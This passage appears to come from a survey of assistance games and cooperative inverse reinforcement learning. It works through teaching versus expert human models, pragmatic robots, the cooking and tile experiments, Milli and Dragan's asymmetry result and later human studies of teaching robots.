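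By the same totals, the person should make one of each when θ is in the interval [41/92, 51/92], or from about 0.446 to 0.554. Making one of each is at least as good as making two staples if 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), which means θ ≥ 41/92, and at least as good as making two paperclips if 51 ≥ 92θ, which means θ ≤ 51/92. One of the paper's peer reviewers objected to the original proof, but Hadfield-Menell (2021) wrote it out in full in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, and readers can check it by hand.

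The interval contains the values of θ for which teaching gains at least as much as the person gives up to teach. A robot that knew θ would make 50 of each over a slightly wider range, from 4/9 to 5/9. At θ = 0.445, for instance, the robot's switch from 90 staples to 50 of each would gain 0.05, but the person would have to give up 0.11 to cause it.

In this example, the robot doesn't have to change what it does when the person starts to teach. If it knows that the person makes one of each throughout the interval, its average θ after seeing one of each is still 0.5, and it still makes 50 of each. After seeing two staples, its average falls to about 0.22, and it still makes 90 staples. So each player's behavior is now the best response to the other's.

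The example proves the theorem, but the average benefit of teaching is small. Over all values of θ, an expert and the robot earn 69 on average, and a teacher and the robot earn about 69.27. A peer reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether the result depends on the person and the robot having different actions. In this example it does, because if the robot had only the person's three options, one of each would never be worth more than two of the item the person prefers, so the person would gain nothing by teaching.

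### Teaching on a grid

A simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows that teaching can also help when both players have the same actions. A simulated person steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, starting from the middle. The robot is then moved to a random square and steers itself. The reward on each square depends on how near it is to several fixed points, each with a weight between −1 and 1. The robot is given the points' locations but not their weights, which it estimates by Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method.

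The expert in this simulation takes the route with the highest reward. The teacher follows a rule that approximates the best response to the robot:

choose the route τ that maximises φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

φ(τ) measures how much of each feature the route collects (roughly, how long it stays near each point), so φ(τ)·θ is the reward for the route. φ_θ is the vector of feature totals the robot would expect, on average, from someone with preferences θ. The second term penalises routes that would mislead the robot about θ, and η sets the weight of that penalty relative to immediate reward. Finding the exact best response would have taken too much computation.

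On a map with two good areas, the expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns where the highest reward is but little else. The teacher visits both areas, which gives the robot extra information it can use if it starts the deployment phase in a random place.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran both kinds of person on the same 500 randomly chosen reward functions, once with 3 features and once with 10. They measured regret, which is the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights. They also measured the distance between the true and estimated weights, and the difference between the behaviour that each would produce (the KL divergence). Hadfield-Menell gives the averages, and lower is better on every measure:

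| | Expert, 3 features | Teacher, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Teacher, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between weights | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Teaching did better on all three measures. With 10 features, though, it reduced regret by nearly three quarters while barely improving the estimate of the weights. The robot had learned enough to act fairly well, but its estimate of what the person wanted was still poor, which could matter if it later worked in a different layout.

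Another reviewer of the 2016 paper wondered whether the expert did badly because the robot saw only one demonstration. That is probably part of the explanation, since an expert who started from many different squares would visit more of the map even without trying to teach. The simulation is therefore good evidence that teaching helps when demonstrations are scarce, but weaker evidence that it helps a robot that can watch someone for months.

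A follow-up test varied how much noise the robot assumed in the teacher's behaviour, and the teacher's regret was lowest at an intermediate level. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. A robot that expects perfect behaviour cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that have the same best route. If the robot expects some noise, each reward function implies its own mixture of routes, and the teacher can choose a route that resembles the right mixture.

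The robot did best when it assumed that the person makes some random mistakes, even though the simulated teacher never makes any. The assumption works here more like a shared code than a description of the person, and it is useful because the teacher knows it and adapts to it. So a human model can improve an assistant without being accurate, at least when the person knows what the model is.

### A claim about experienced users

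Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded from the theorem and the simulation that we should expect experienced users of systems that learn from demonstrations to choose demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, instead of ones that maximise reward. Designers should therefore expect users to violate the expert assumption.

The teaching model makes predictions that none of the earlier human models made. For the person with θ = 0.49, the optimal model predicts two staples. The Boltzmann model with β = 1, applied to the immediate rewards of 1.02, 1 and 0.98, predicts each option about a third of the time. The teaching model predicts one of each, every time. It also predicts that the person will go back to making two staples if the robot leaves the room, whereas the other two models predict the same behaviour with or without the robot. An experiment could check this difference, so in Lakatos's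 terms the change is theoretically progressive.

The 2016 paper shows that a person who understood the robot's learning method would gain by teaching it. Every person in the paper is simulated, so it contains no evidence that real people would do this, which depends on whether they understand the method well enough and whether they bother. In the paperclip example, the user has to know that the robot will interpret two staples as a strong preference and respond by making 90 more.

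### A robot that expects to be taught

If people do teach, a robot that treats them as experts is using the wrong human model. The robot could expect teaching instead, but the person can then choose different actions in response, which the robot should expect in turn. This process stops at once in the paperclip example, but in general it may not, because the person has to reason about what the robot believes, the robot has to reason about that reasoning, and so on.

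Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid the regress in their first theorem by imagining a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule, such as "make tomatoes if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich". The person looks up their own θ in the rule and acts. This turns the game into a POMDP in which only the state of the world and θ matter. So there is always a best pair of policies in which the robot needs to remember only its current belief about θ.

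The theorem describes the best that two perfectly rational players could do if they agreed on everything before the person learned θ. But the 2016 paper acknowledges that nobody can prescribe the rule a real person follows.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaces the perfectly rational person with one who teaches but makes mistakes. It adapts a model of human teaching in which the teacher chooses examples with the learner's beliefs in mind, and the learner knows this. The teacher in the original model aims to give the learner the right belief, whereas the person in the adapted version just wants the task to succeed, and teaches only to the extent that a better-informed robot would help more.

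Their solution has four parts, which apply at every step of the game:

1. The robot acts, and the person sees what it is doing and responds. The person follows the Boltzmann rule, choosing action a_H with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)). Here Q is the total reward the team can expect, and it depends on the robot's belief b as well as on the state s and both actions.
2. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using those same probabilities as the likelihood: b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) · b(θ).
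3. When it is next the robot's turn, it takes the action with the highest expected Q, averaging over its belief about θ and over what the person might do.
4. Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of continuing from the new state and the new belief b′.

The person is pedagogic because Q depends on the belief b, so an action can now be valuable for the belief it produces, even if it does nothing for the task. The robot is pragmatic because its likelihood in the second part comes from a person who reasons this way.

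These definitions are circular. Q depends on the next belief, the next belief depends on how likely the person's action was under each θ, and those probabilities depend on Q. Fisac and colleagues deal with this by working backwards from the end of the game. At each step they look for a fixed point, meaning a way of acting and a way of interpreting actions that are consistent with each other.

They tried the method on a simulated cooking task called ChefWorld. In one case, the person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. On the second turn, the person waits. Someone who wanted salad and knew the robot was learning would have added spinach instead, so the pragmatic robot infers that the person wants soup and helps make it. A literal robot, which assumes that people act as if it already knew the recipe, doesn't draw this conclusion, and the meal fails. The person takes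 the same actions with both robots, so the improvement here comes entirely from how the robot interprets them.

Fisac and colleagues also calculated how often the team would make the right meal when there were four possible recipes:

| Reliability of the person | Literal person and literal robot | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
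| perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching makes little difference at β = 1, because a person has to be fairly reliable for the robot to learn much from their choices. The right meal is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, so at β = 1 the person chooses an action that guarantees the meal over one that ruins it by odds of at most 2.7 to 1. At β = 5 the odds can reach 148 to 1.

The right-hand column of the table has both a different person and a different robot, so the table can't show which of them is responsible for the gain. The people in the table also exist only in the calculation. Fisac and colleagues describe their human model as "empirically validated", but this refers to earlier research on how people choose and teach, not to tests with their robot.

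### Putting the person's choice inside the robot's plan

Both solutions were too slow for all but tiny problems. The coordinator has to consider every rule the person could follow, and each rule assigns an action to every θ. With |A^H| actions for the person, |A^R| for the robot and |Θ| possible preferences, there are |A^H|^|Θ| × |A^R| combinations at each step. If each player can make one of two ingredients or wait, two recipes give 27 combinations and six recipes give 2,187.

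Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid most of this work. Methods for solving a POMDP usually build up conditional plans for the robot, such as "make meat now, then make bread if the person makes bread, or tomatoes if the person makes tomatoes". They record how well each plan would turn out under every possible θ. The person, unlike the robot, knows which θ is true, so these values are exactly what the person needs to choose a response.

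Let σ be a plan in which the robot takes action a_R now and continues with plan v(a_H) if the person takes action a_H. Let s stand for the state of the world together with θ, and α_σ(s) for the value of the plan in s. The calculation starts with the last step of the game and moves backwards. At each step it first finds how good each of the person's actions would be under the plan:

Q_H(s, a_H, σ) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · α_v(a_H)(s′)

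It then uses the human model to turn these values into probabilities, and averages over them to get the value of the whole plan:

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ Σ_a_H π_H(a_H | Q_H) · Q_H(s, a_H, σ)

For a perfectly rational person, the sum over actions becomes the highest Q_H. The robot then weights the value for each θ by its belief in that θ and picks the best plan. It no longer needs to search through rules for the person, because the calculation already accounts for what the person would do. The number of options at each step falls from |A^H|^|Θ| × |A^R| to |A^R|.

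In a cooking task with two ingredients, the standard exact method took 4.4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three, and ran out of memory with four. Malik and colleagues' version took about 0.3 seconds with six. Adding ingredients was harder for both methods, but Malik and colleagues' version solved a three-ingredient problem in five seconds, while the standard method failed to finish in two hours. An approximate version solved a game with about 10 billion states. But Lazarski and Fisac wrote in 2026 that solutions of this kind still required too much computation to find while a robot is working, and they proposed a shortcut for a special class of games.

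The added speed is useful, but the change in the second equation matters more for the theory. The equation works for any human model in which the probability of an action depends on its value Q_H. Special cases include the optimal person, the Boltzmann-rational person, and someone who picks at random one time in ten. The 2016 result about best policies held only for a perfectly rational person. Malik and colleagues could have made the calculation faster without lifting that restriction, but they lifted it, and their method gives the robot's policy as a function of the person's unreliability. Lakatos valued this kind of generalisation in mathematics because it covers the exceptions instead of excluding them.

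The method still makes the strong assumption that the person knows the robot's plan, because the values in Q_H already include everything the robot will do in response. It can handle people who see the right action and sometimes fail to take it, but it is less suited to careful people who are wrong about how the robot will react.

Suppose a sandwich needs one meat and two breads, and a soup needs one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. The robot begins with meat. A literal person who wants soup is equally likely to start with any of the three ingredients, and one who wants a sandwich is equally likely to start with meat or bread. If the robot sees bread, the odds shift only from even to 3 to 2 in favour of the sandwich, so it may well guess wrong. In Malik and colleagues' solution, a pedagogic person who wants soup always makes tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting wastes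 a turn, but it lets the robot infer which meal the person wants. In their three-ingredient tests with various numbers of recipes, the person and robot always made the right meal under the teaching solution, but failed up to half the time under the literal one.

### When the robot expects the wrong kind of person

Malik and colleagues then separated the two changes that Fisac and colleagues had made together. They planned for four kinds of simulated person and paired each of the resulting robots with all four, in a cooking task with three ingredients and four recipes. The table gives the proportion of meals that came out right, with the spread the paper reports:

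| The robot expects | Person is pedagogic, rational | Person is pedagogic, Boltzmann | Person is literal, rational | Person is literal, Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pedagogic, rational | 1.00 | 0.961 ± 0.16 | 0.743 ± 0.46 | 0.357 ± 0.47 |
| pedagogic, Boltzmann | 1.00 | 0.969 ± 0.16 | 0.686 ± 0.47 | 0.409 ± 0.49 |
| literal, rational | 1.00 | 0.972 ± 0.17 | 0.698 ± 0.45 | 0.378 ± 0.47 |
| literal, Boltzmann | 0.754 ± 0.43 | 0.752 ± 0.44 | 0.667 ± 0.47 | 0.484 ± 0.50 |

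A pragmatic robot that expects a rational teacher makes the right meal every time if it gets one. If the person is rational but literal, meaning they don't teach, its success rate drops to 0.743. Most of the drop happens because a literal person gives less information, whatever the robot expects. Even a robot that correctly expects a rational literal person has a success rate of only 0.698 with one.

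The first column of scores weakens the case for a pragmatic robot. A robot that expects a rational literal person also scores 1.00 when the person is a rational teacher. In this task, then, the robot gained nothing by expecting to be taught, provided that it assumed a rational person. The person's behavior affects success here far more than the robot's assumption does. Averaged over all four robots, success ranges from 0.94 with a rational teacher to 0.41 with a Boltzmann-rational literal person. Averaged over all four people, three of the robots score between 0.76 and 0.77, and the one that expects a Boltzmann-rational literal person scores 0.66.

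Small differences in the table mean very little. A robot that has planned perfectly for a certain kind of person should do at least as well with that person as any other robot. So the 0.743 can't reflect a real advantage over the 0.698, and the gap must come from chance or imperfect planning. The spreads are wide because each meal counts as either 1 or 0. They show how much single attempts vary, not how precisely the averages are known.

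In a larger test with ten kinds of simulated person, teams again did much better when the person taught. Some of these simulated people acted at random one time in ten or one time in a hundred, and some had a built-in preference for waiting. Apart from a very preliminary pilot study with 12 participants, all of Malik and colleagues' results come from simulated people. The table therefore shows how much teaching would help in this kitchen, but not how much teaching a robot will get.

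### Agreeing on what an action means

Teaching by action also needs some agreement about what the actions mean. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person pressing a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for blue works, but so does pressing blue for red, as long as the robot interprets it that way. Both codes are fixed points of the equations, so the equations alone don't determine which one to use. People often settle on the more obvious code without discussing it, and Fisac and colleagues suggest that robots will need to do the same.

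The cooking task has the same ambiguity. Hadfield-Menell describes another good solution for the sandwich and the soup, in which the robot starts with bread and the person asks for a sandwich by making the second slice. Both this solution and the one in which the person waits take two rounds.

A person and a robot can also get stuck with a poor code. Hadfield-Menell proves this with two possible sets of preferences that differ only over lava, which the robot won't encounter until after training. Several training routes are equally good, so the person could use the choice of route to tell the robot whether to avoid lava. But if the robot ignores the choice, the person has no reason to choose carefully, and if the person chooses at random, the robot is right to ignore it. Neither can do better by changing alone, even though both would gain if they changed together.

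The harm from a misunderstanding depends on whether the person's actions also contribute to the task. In another of Hadfield-Menell's examples, a person is still learning which of several slot machines pays best. The person suggests a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and only the person sees the payout. The suggestions earn nothing, so the person can use them purely as a code for past payouts, such as by repeating a suggestion after a win and changing it after a loss. With a good code that both understand, the pair can sometimes learn as fast as if the robot saw the payouts itself. If the robot misinterprets the code, the pair can end up with the lowest possible reward.

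Hadfield-Menell argues that the cooking results hold up better because a pedagogic person still has to attend to making the meal. This seems right for most of the signals in that task. Someone who prepares tomatoes has also made part of the soup, so even a literal robot can guess what they want. Waiting is an exception because it contributes nothing to either meal, and a robot that didn't know what the wait meant might think the person had been interrupted.

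## Does the teaching assumption hold for real people?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users would teach a robot instead of simply doing the task well, but their paper included only simulated people. Evidence about real people came from cognitive science, where researchers already had models of how teachers choose examples. For teaching the idea of an even number, for instance, 2, 18 and 202 are better examples than 2, 2 and 2, because a learner who saw only twos might think the lesson was about the number 2. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked whether people choose their actions in a similar way when they demonstrate a task.

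### Doing a task and showing it

Their main experiment used a grid of coloured tiles. Participants moved around the grid to a yellow goal worth 10 points, and each point paid two cents. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were 2³ = 8 possible reward functions.

Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online and left out two with incomplete data. Everyone first practised with all eight reward functions. The researchers then told them which colours were safe and asked half of them just to do the task. They told the other half that another person would watch their moves and then use what the moves revealed on a different grid. The watcher's points would be added to the participant's own bonus.

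The teaching model in the 2016 paper starts from a literal observer, who uses Bayes' rule and assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. The teacher then prefers routes that would lead this observer to the truth:

P_show(j | R) ∝ P_obs(R | j)^α

Here j is a route, R is the true reward function, and P_obs(R | j) is the observer's belief in R after seeing the route. The number α measures how strongly the teacher favours informative routes. If orange and cyan are both safe, for example, the modelled teacher favours a detour across both colours, even when the shortest route crosses neither.

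People told to show the task changed their behaviour in the ways the model predicted:

| Average behaviour | Told to do the task | Told to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after reaching the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The largest change was in how often people returned to tiles they had already visited. People who were teaching often went back and forth between safe tiles of different colours, which does not help them reach the goal but lets a watcher learn a lot about the tiles.

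Carelessness could also make people wander, so we need to rule out random behaviour. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, fitted two models to each of the same 58 people. In the first, the person plans only for points, while in the second, the person also cares what the watcher comes to believe. The second model includes the first as a special case, so it can never fit worse, but any improvement could be due to chance. For people who were just doing the task, the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). For those who were showing it, the second model fitted far better (p < 10⁻³⁹).

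The two groups earned about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles didn't lose them any. So the experiment is good evidence that people will teach when it takes only a little of their time. But the 2016 theorem depends on a person who gives up some reward to teach, as in the paperclip example, and nobody in the tile experiment had to do that.

A smaller experiment in the 2016 paper had three possible goals on a plain grid. When two equally short routes reached a goal, people who were showing more often chose the one that did not also lead towards another goal (1.82 times out of 3, against 1.05 for people who were doing). They also swerved more often on the way to the goal in the lower right corner, changing direction repeatedly, which the model had not predicted. Ho and colleagues suggest that people swerved to signal a direct path to the goal, which would mean they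 were using a signal that the model didn't contain.

The teaching also helped a standard IRL program, which recovered the reward functions more accurately from the showing group's moves even though it was designed for demonstrators who are only doing a task. A robot can therefore benefit from teaching without being designed for it, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulation.

### Was the prediction new?

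The tile experiment and the CIRL paper appeared at the same conference, in Barcelona in December 2016, so CIRL was not accommodating an established fact. The teaching theorem also doesn't need any human data. The prediction therefore counts as novel by Zahar's standard.

The answer is less clear by Musgrave's standard, because it depends on which rival theory is used for comparison. The optimal and Boltzmann-rational models predict no difference between doing and showing, so the result favours the teaching assumption over both. But Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths had published a model of teaching by example in 2014. Ho and colleagues derived their predictions from that model, not from assistance games, and cite the CIRL paper only as related work. The experiment therefore confirms something assistance-game theory shares with an existing theory in psychology.

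The tile experiment also did not directly test the prediction by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which was about experienced users of learning machines. The participants were new to the task, believed that they were teaching another person, and got no feedback on how well their teaching worked.

### Which misunderstanding is worse?

If some people teach and others don't, a designer has to decide which kind the robot should expect. Milli and Dragan (2019) illustrate the choice in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* with a robot that doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show the robot that it's allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

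Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3. A pragmatic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was literal, the pragmatic robot has become certain of something that may be false. If the person was a teacher, the literal robot's belief has moved in the right direction but not far enough.

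Milli and Dragan prove that a similar asymmetry holds in every game where the person and the robot share a payoff. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic person, and R₀ and R₁ the literal and pragmatic robot. U is the payoff of a pair. Each robot is the best response to the person it expects, and the pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal person does. Then:

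1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because teaching a literal robot does no harm.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

A literal robot with a teacher therefore never does worse than a pragmatic robot with a literal person. The proof holds even if the teacher is imperfectly rational and teaches badly, as long as their attempts to teach are no worse for the literal robot than their ordinary behaviour.

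The two mismatched pairs differ in the person as well as the robot, though, and a designer can usually choose only the robot. The pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one when the person teaches, but does no better and may do worse when the person is literal. Which robot does better on average therefore depends on how many people teach and how large each difference is, and the theorem doesn't settle either of those. It does guarantee that the literal robot's worst result is at least as good as the pragmatic robot's, which gives a cautious designer a reason to choose the literal robot.

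### A surprise in the human data

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the demonstrations from the tile experiment. They used human models that Ho, Littman and colleagues had published in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (2018), with the settings that best matched those demonstrations. The literal person is Boltzmann-rational. The pedagogic person is also Boltzmann-rational but gets a bonus for each move that raises the literal robot's belief in the true reward function. Each robot watched a demonstration and guessed which of the eight reward functions was true.

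As the theorem implies, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, which contradicts the first line of the ranking. This second difference was not statistically significant, so the data don't show that expecting to be taught is harmful when people do teach. But it brought no detectable benefit either, even though the robot's human model had been tuned to those same people.

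The proof is still correct. Its first line assumes that the pragmatic robot is the best response to the teacher, but the robot in the test was a best response only to a model of the teacher. When Milli and Dragan replaced the real teachers with simulated ones that followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better, as expected.

Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group were not teaching, so they checked whether the literal model or the teaching model fitted each person better. The literal model fitted better for 89.7% of the people told to do the task, but the teaching model fitted better for only 70.0% of those told to teach. They then simulated a group in which people followed the teaching model 70.0% of the time and acted literally otherwise. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

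In a second simulation, each person made some pedagogic moves and some literal ones. An even mixture best fitted the teaching group as a whole, and when every simulated person used it, the pragmatic robot was right 97% of the time. But when each simulated person used the mixture that best fitted one of the real participants, accuracy fell to 90% again. Some participants were almost entirely pedagogic and others almost entirely literal, and the pragmatic robot is apparently less accurate with such a group than with people who all teach half the time.

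This diagnosis explains only part of the result. Even at 90%, the pragmatic robot would have beaten the literal one, but with the real teachers it didn't. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must depart from the model in other ways that nobody has identified, and that the literal robot is less sensitive to them. The unpredicted swerving in the earlier experiment may be one such departure.

### Better prediction, worse inference

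One way to fix this is to give the pragmatic robot a human model that predicts people better. Milli and Dragan tried the mixture of pedagogic and literal moves, which fitted the teaching group much better than either pure model but did not improve the robot's guesses.

They explain how this can happen with an example of nine observations, which we can set in the kitchen. The person wants coffee on three mornings and tea on the other six, and the robot sees one action each morning. The table shows how many times each action occurred and the probabilities that two human models assign to it.

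| | Reach for the grinder | Fill the kettle | Reach for the teapot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants coffee: observed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wants coffee: both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Wants tea: observed | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Wants tea: model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Wants tea: model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly. We score each model's predictions by multiplying the probabilities it gives to the nine actions. Model 1 scores (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.0033, and model 2 scores (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008. Model 1 is therefore the better predictor of what the person does, with a score four times as high.

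Now suppose that the robot has to infer the drink from the action, and that it starts each morning with even odds. Under both models the grinder proves that the person wants coffee and the teapot proves that they want tea, so only the three kettle mornings matter. Under model 1, filling the kettle is equally likely for both drinks, so the robot gives probability 1/2 to the right drink each time, and its score is (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Under model 2, filling the kettle makes tea twice as likely as coffee. The robot gives 1/3 to the right drink on the one coffee morning and 2/3 on the two tea mornings, and scores 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148. The worse predictor makes the better inferences. (Milli and Dragan's paper misprints the last score as 1/3 × (2/3)³, which would reverse the conclusion, but the probabilities in its own tables give 4/27.)

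The example is correct, but it works because the robot's prior is wrong. The person wanted tea on two thirds of the mornings, and model 2's exaggerated link between tea and the kettle happens to make up for the robot's even odds. If the robot starts with a probability of 2/3 for tea, the better predictor again scores higher, with 4/27 (about 0.148) for model 1 and 16/125 (0.128) for model 2. A wrong prior can't explain what happened with the tiles, because each participant demonstrated all eight reward functions and the robot's even prior was therefore right.

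When two human models are both imperfect, there is another way the better predictor of behaviour can be worse at inferring preferences. A model's predictive score improves when it gets any detail of behaviour right, including details that have nothing to do with preferences, such as which hand somebody uses. These details cancel out in Bayes' rule, so predicting them doesn't improve the inference. A model might predict them very well, get the link between actions and preferences slightly wrong, and still have the higher predictive score. A good fit to behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a human model will help a robot learn what people want. Scoring models on their inferences would be more relevant, but Milli and Dragan note that this is harder to optimise for, because each score depends on what the model implies about every other possible preference.

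### The case for a robot that is easier to steer

Lazarski and Fisac replied to this criticism in 2026. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, and so gives the person more control, whether or not its model of the person is accurate.

Their argument starts from the block-building task. If a literal robot's prior belief in the first shape is b, seeing a block placed at the side can't raise that belief above 2b/(1 + b), because the same move also suits the second shape. When b = 0.2, the limit is one third. More generally, if k actions are optimal for the true goal and m for the only alternative, and the person takes an action that is optimal for both, the limit is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

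The robot places the next block for whichever shape it thinks more likely, so it helps build the first shape only if its belief in that shape exceeds one half. That can't happen if b is below one third. Someone who wants the first shape then has no way to get it. Whether they place a block on top or at the side, the robot places one in the other position and completes the second shape. Lazarski and Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning that the person can't correct its mistake in time.

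One round of mutual reasoning removes the ceiling. The pragmatic robot imagines a literal person, then a literal robot watching that person, and then a teacher who knows how the literal robot would respond. The imagined literal robot is Boltzmann-rational, so it sometimes places the wrong block. A correct block is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. With a prior of 0.2 and β = 1 for the imagined robot, these payoffs give the teacher the following expected rewards:

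| | Place a block at the side | Place a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher wants the first shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Teacher wants the second shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A perfectly rational teacher therefore uses the side for the first shape and the top for the second, and a pragmatic robot that expects this is certain of the goal after one move. This works only because the imagined robot sometimes makes mistakes. If it always chose its best move, the teacher would get 0 from either action when they wanted the first shape and 2 from either action when they wanted the second, so they would have no reason to prefer one action to the other.

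Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough to find a best pair of policies when the game meets two conditions and both players are close to perfectly rational. Each goal must have best signals that it shares with no other goal, so the person needs at least as many actions as there are goals. Signalling must also not reduce the person's reward. The paperclip example fails both conditions, because it has infinitely many values of θ but only three actions, and the person with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 in reward to teach.

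The requirement of near-perfect rationality is also demanding. With the same payoffs and a teacher at β = 1, seeing a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the first shape only from 0.2 to about 0.31, and the robot still builds the wrong shape. At β = 3, the belief reaches about 0.53, just enough to change what the robot does.

Lazarski and Fisac tested the method by calculating the robot's belief in this block-building task for a range of priors and values of β. No real people took part, so the test didn't measure how many users would teach. We can still use the payoffs to work out what happens when users don't teach. The table gives the average reward at b = 0.2 for a perfectly rational person who wants the first shape one time in five.

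| | Person teaches | Person is literal |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 2 | 1.2 |
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The pragmatic robot gains 0.4 with a teacher and loses 0.4 with a literal person, so it does better on average only if more than half of people teach. For any prior b below one third, the share of teachers has to exceed (1 − 3b)/(1 − b), which is 78% at b = 0.1. In the tile data, 70.0% of the teaching group fitted the teaching model. That would be enough to pass the 50% threshold but not the 78% one. The share of people who teach probably varies a lot between tasks, however.

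Averages leave out part of Lazarski and Fisac's point. With the literal robot, everyone who wants the less likely shape fails, whatever they do, whereas with the pragmatic robot, the people who fail want the likelier shape and happen to place their block at the side. They could succeed next time by placing it on top. The pragmatic robot therefore gives people more control, but only those who know or can discover its code will benefit. Milli and Dragan's objection still applies to first-time users. To find out whether it applies to experienced users, researchers would have to let people work with both robots repeatedly and see whether they learn the signals.

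### Newer evidence about human teachers

Human learners can make some use of knowing that they are being taught. Ho and colleagues (2020) showed the tile demonstrations to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator was showing the task rather than only doing it. Telling participants that the demonstrator was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14, an effect that was barely significant.

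The instruction raised observers' confidence about as much as a better demonstration did, but improved their accuracy much less. This resembles the pragmatic robot's overconfidence in the grass example. However, a pragmatic observer should do no better than a literal one when the demonstrator is only doing the task, and Ho and colleagues found no sign that the instruction helped less in that case. The instruction may simply have made people pay closer attention.

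In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked a larger group of 151 people to teach a learner three short patterns by making a necklace of ten orange and green beads. Suppose the patterns are 000, 11 and 001, where 0 and 1 stand for the two colours. The necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain all three patterns, but the first is also consistent with 13 wrong sets of patterns and the second with 46. A teaching model that favours necklaces with fewer wrong interpretations predicted people's choices better than a model that picks any valid necklace at random.

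When 295 other people tried to learn the patterns, they did better with the teaching model's necklaces than with random ones, and best with necklaces made by people. The teachers seem to have expected learners to read from left to right, and adding this expectation to the model improved its fit. A robot using the standard teaching model would not account for it. The study is further evidence that people teach, and it identifies one of the unmodelled habits that Milli and Dragan had suspected.

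The learners in both of these studies were people. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) studied a machine learner instead (this is Chien-Ju Ho, not the Mark Ho of the tile experiments). In five studies, people played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. The researchers told some of them that their decisions would train an AI system, and those people held out for a fair share more often, even when it cost them money. Unlike in the tile experiment, people gave up some reward when they thought a machine was learning from them.

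It is less clear that the participants changed their behaviour in order to teach. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU, Kool says that they may not have been thinking about future consequences, and may just have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The researchers didn't ask about motives. The article also says that the change persisted after the researchers told people their decisions were no longer training an AI, and that each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants. The teaching model predicts the opposite, since a person who gives up reward only to inform a robot should stop when the robot stops learning. Habit may explain why the change persisted, but a robot that interpreted the later choices as either teaching or ordinary behaviour could be wrong about what the person wanted.

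People also think teaching a robot involves more than choosing informative actions. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One was a cleaning robot, and the other was an arm that had to push a box of medication to a patient. After each video, the researchers asked how the viewer would help the robot learn. Across the 204 answers, some people wanted to demonstrate the task, while others wanted to praise or punish, correct a particular movement, or tell the robot facts such as where the furniture was. Some would have deliberately done nothing so that the robot could learn by itself.

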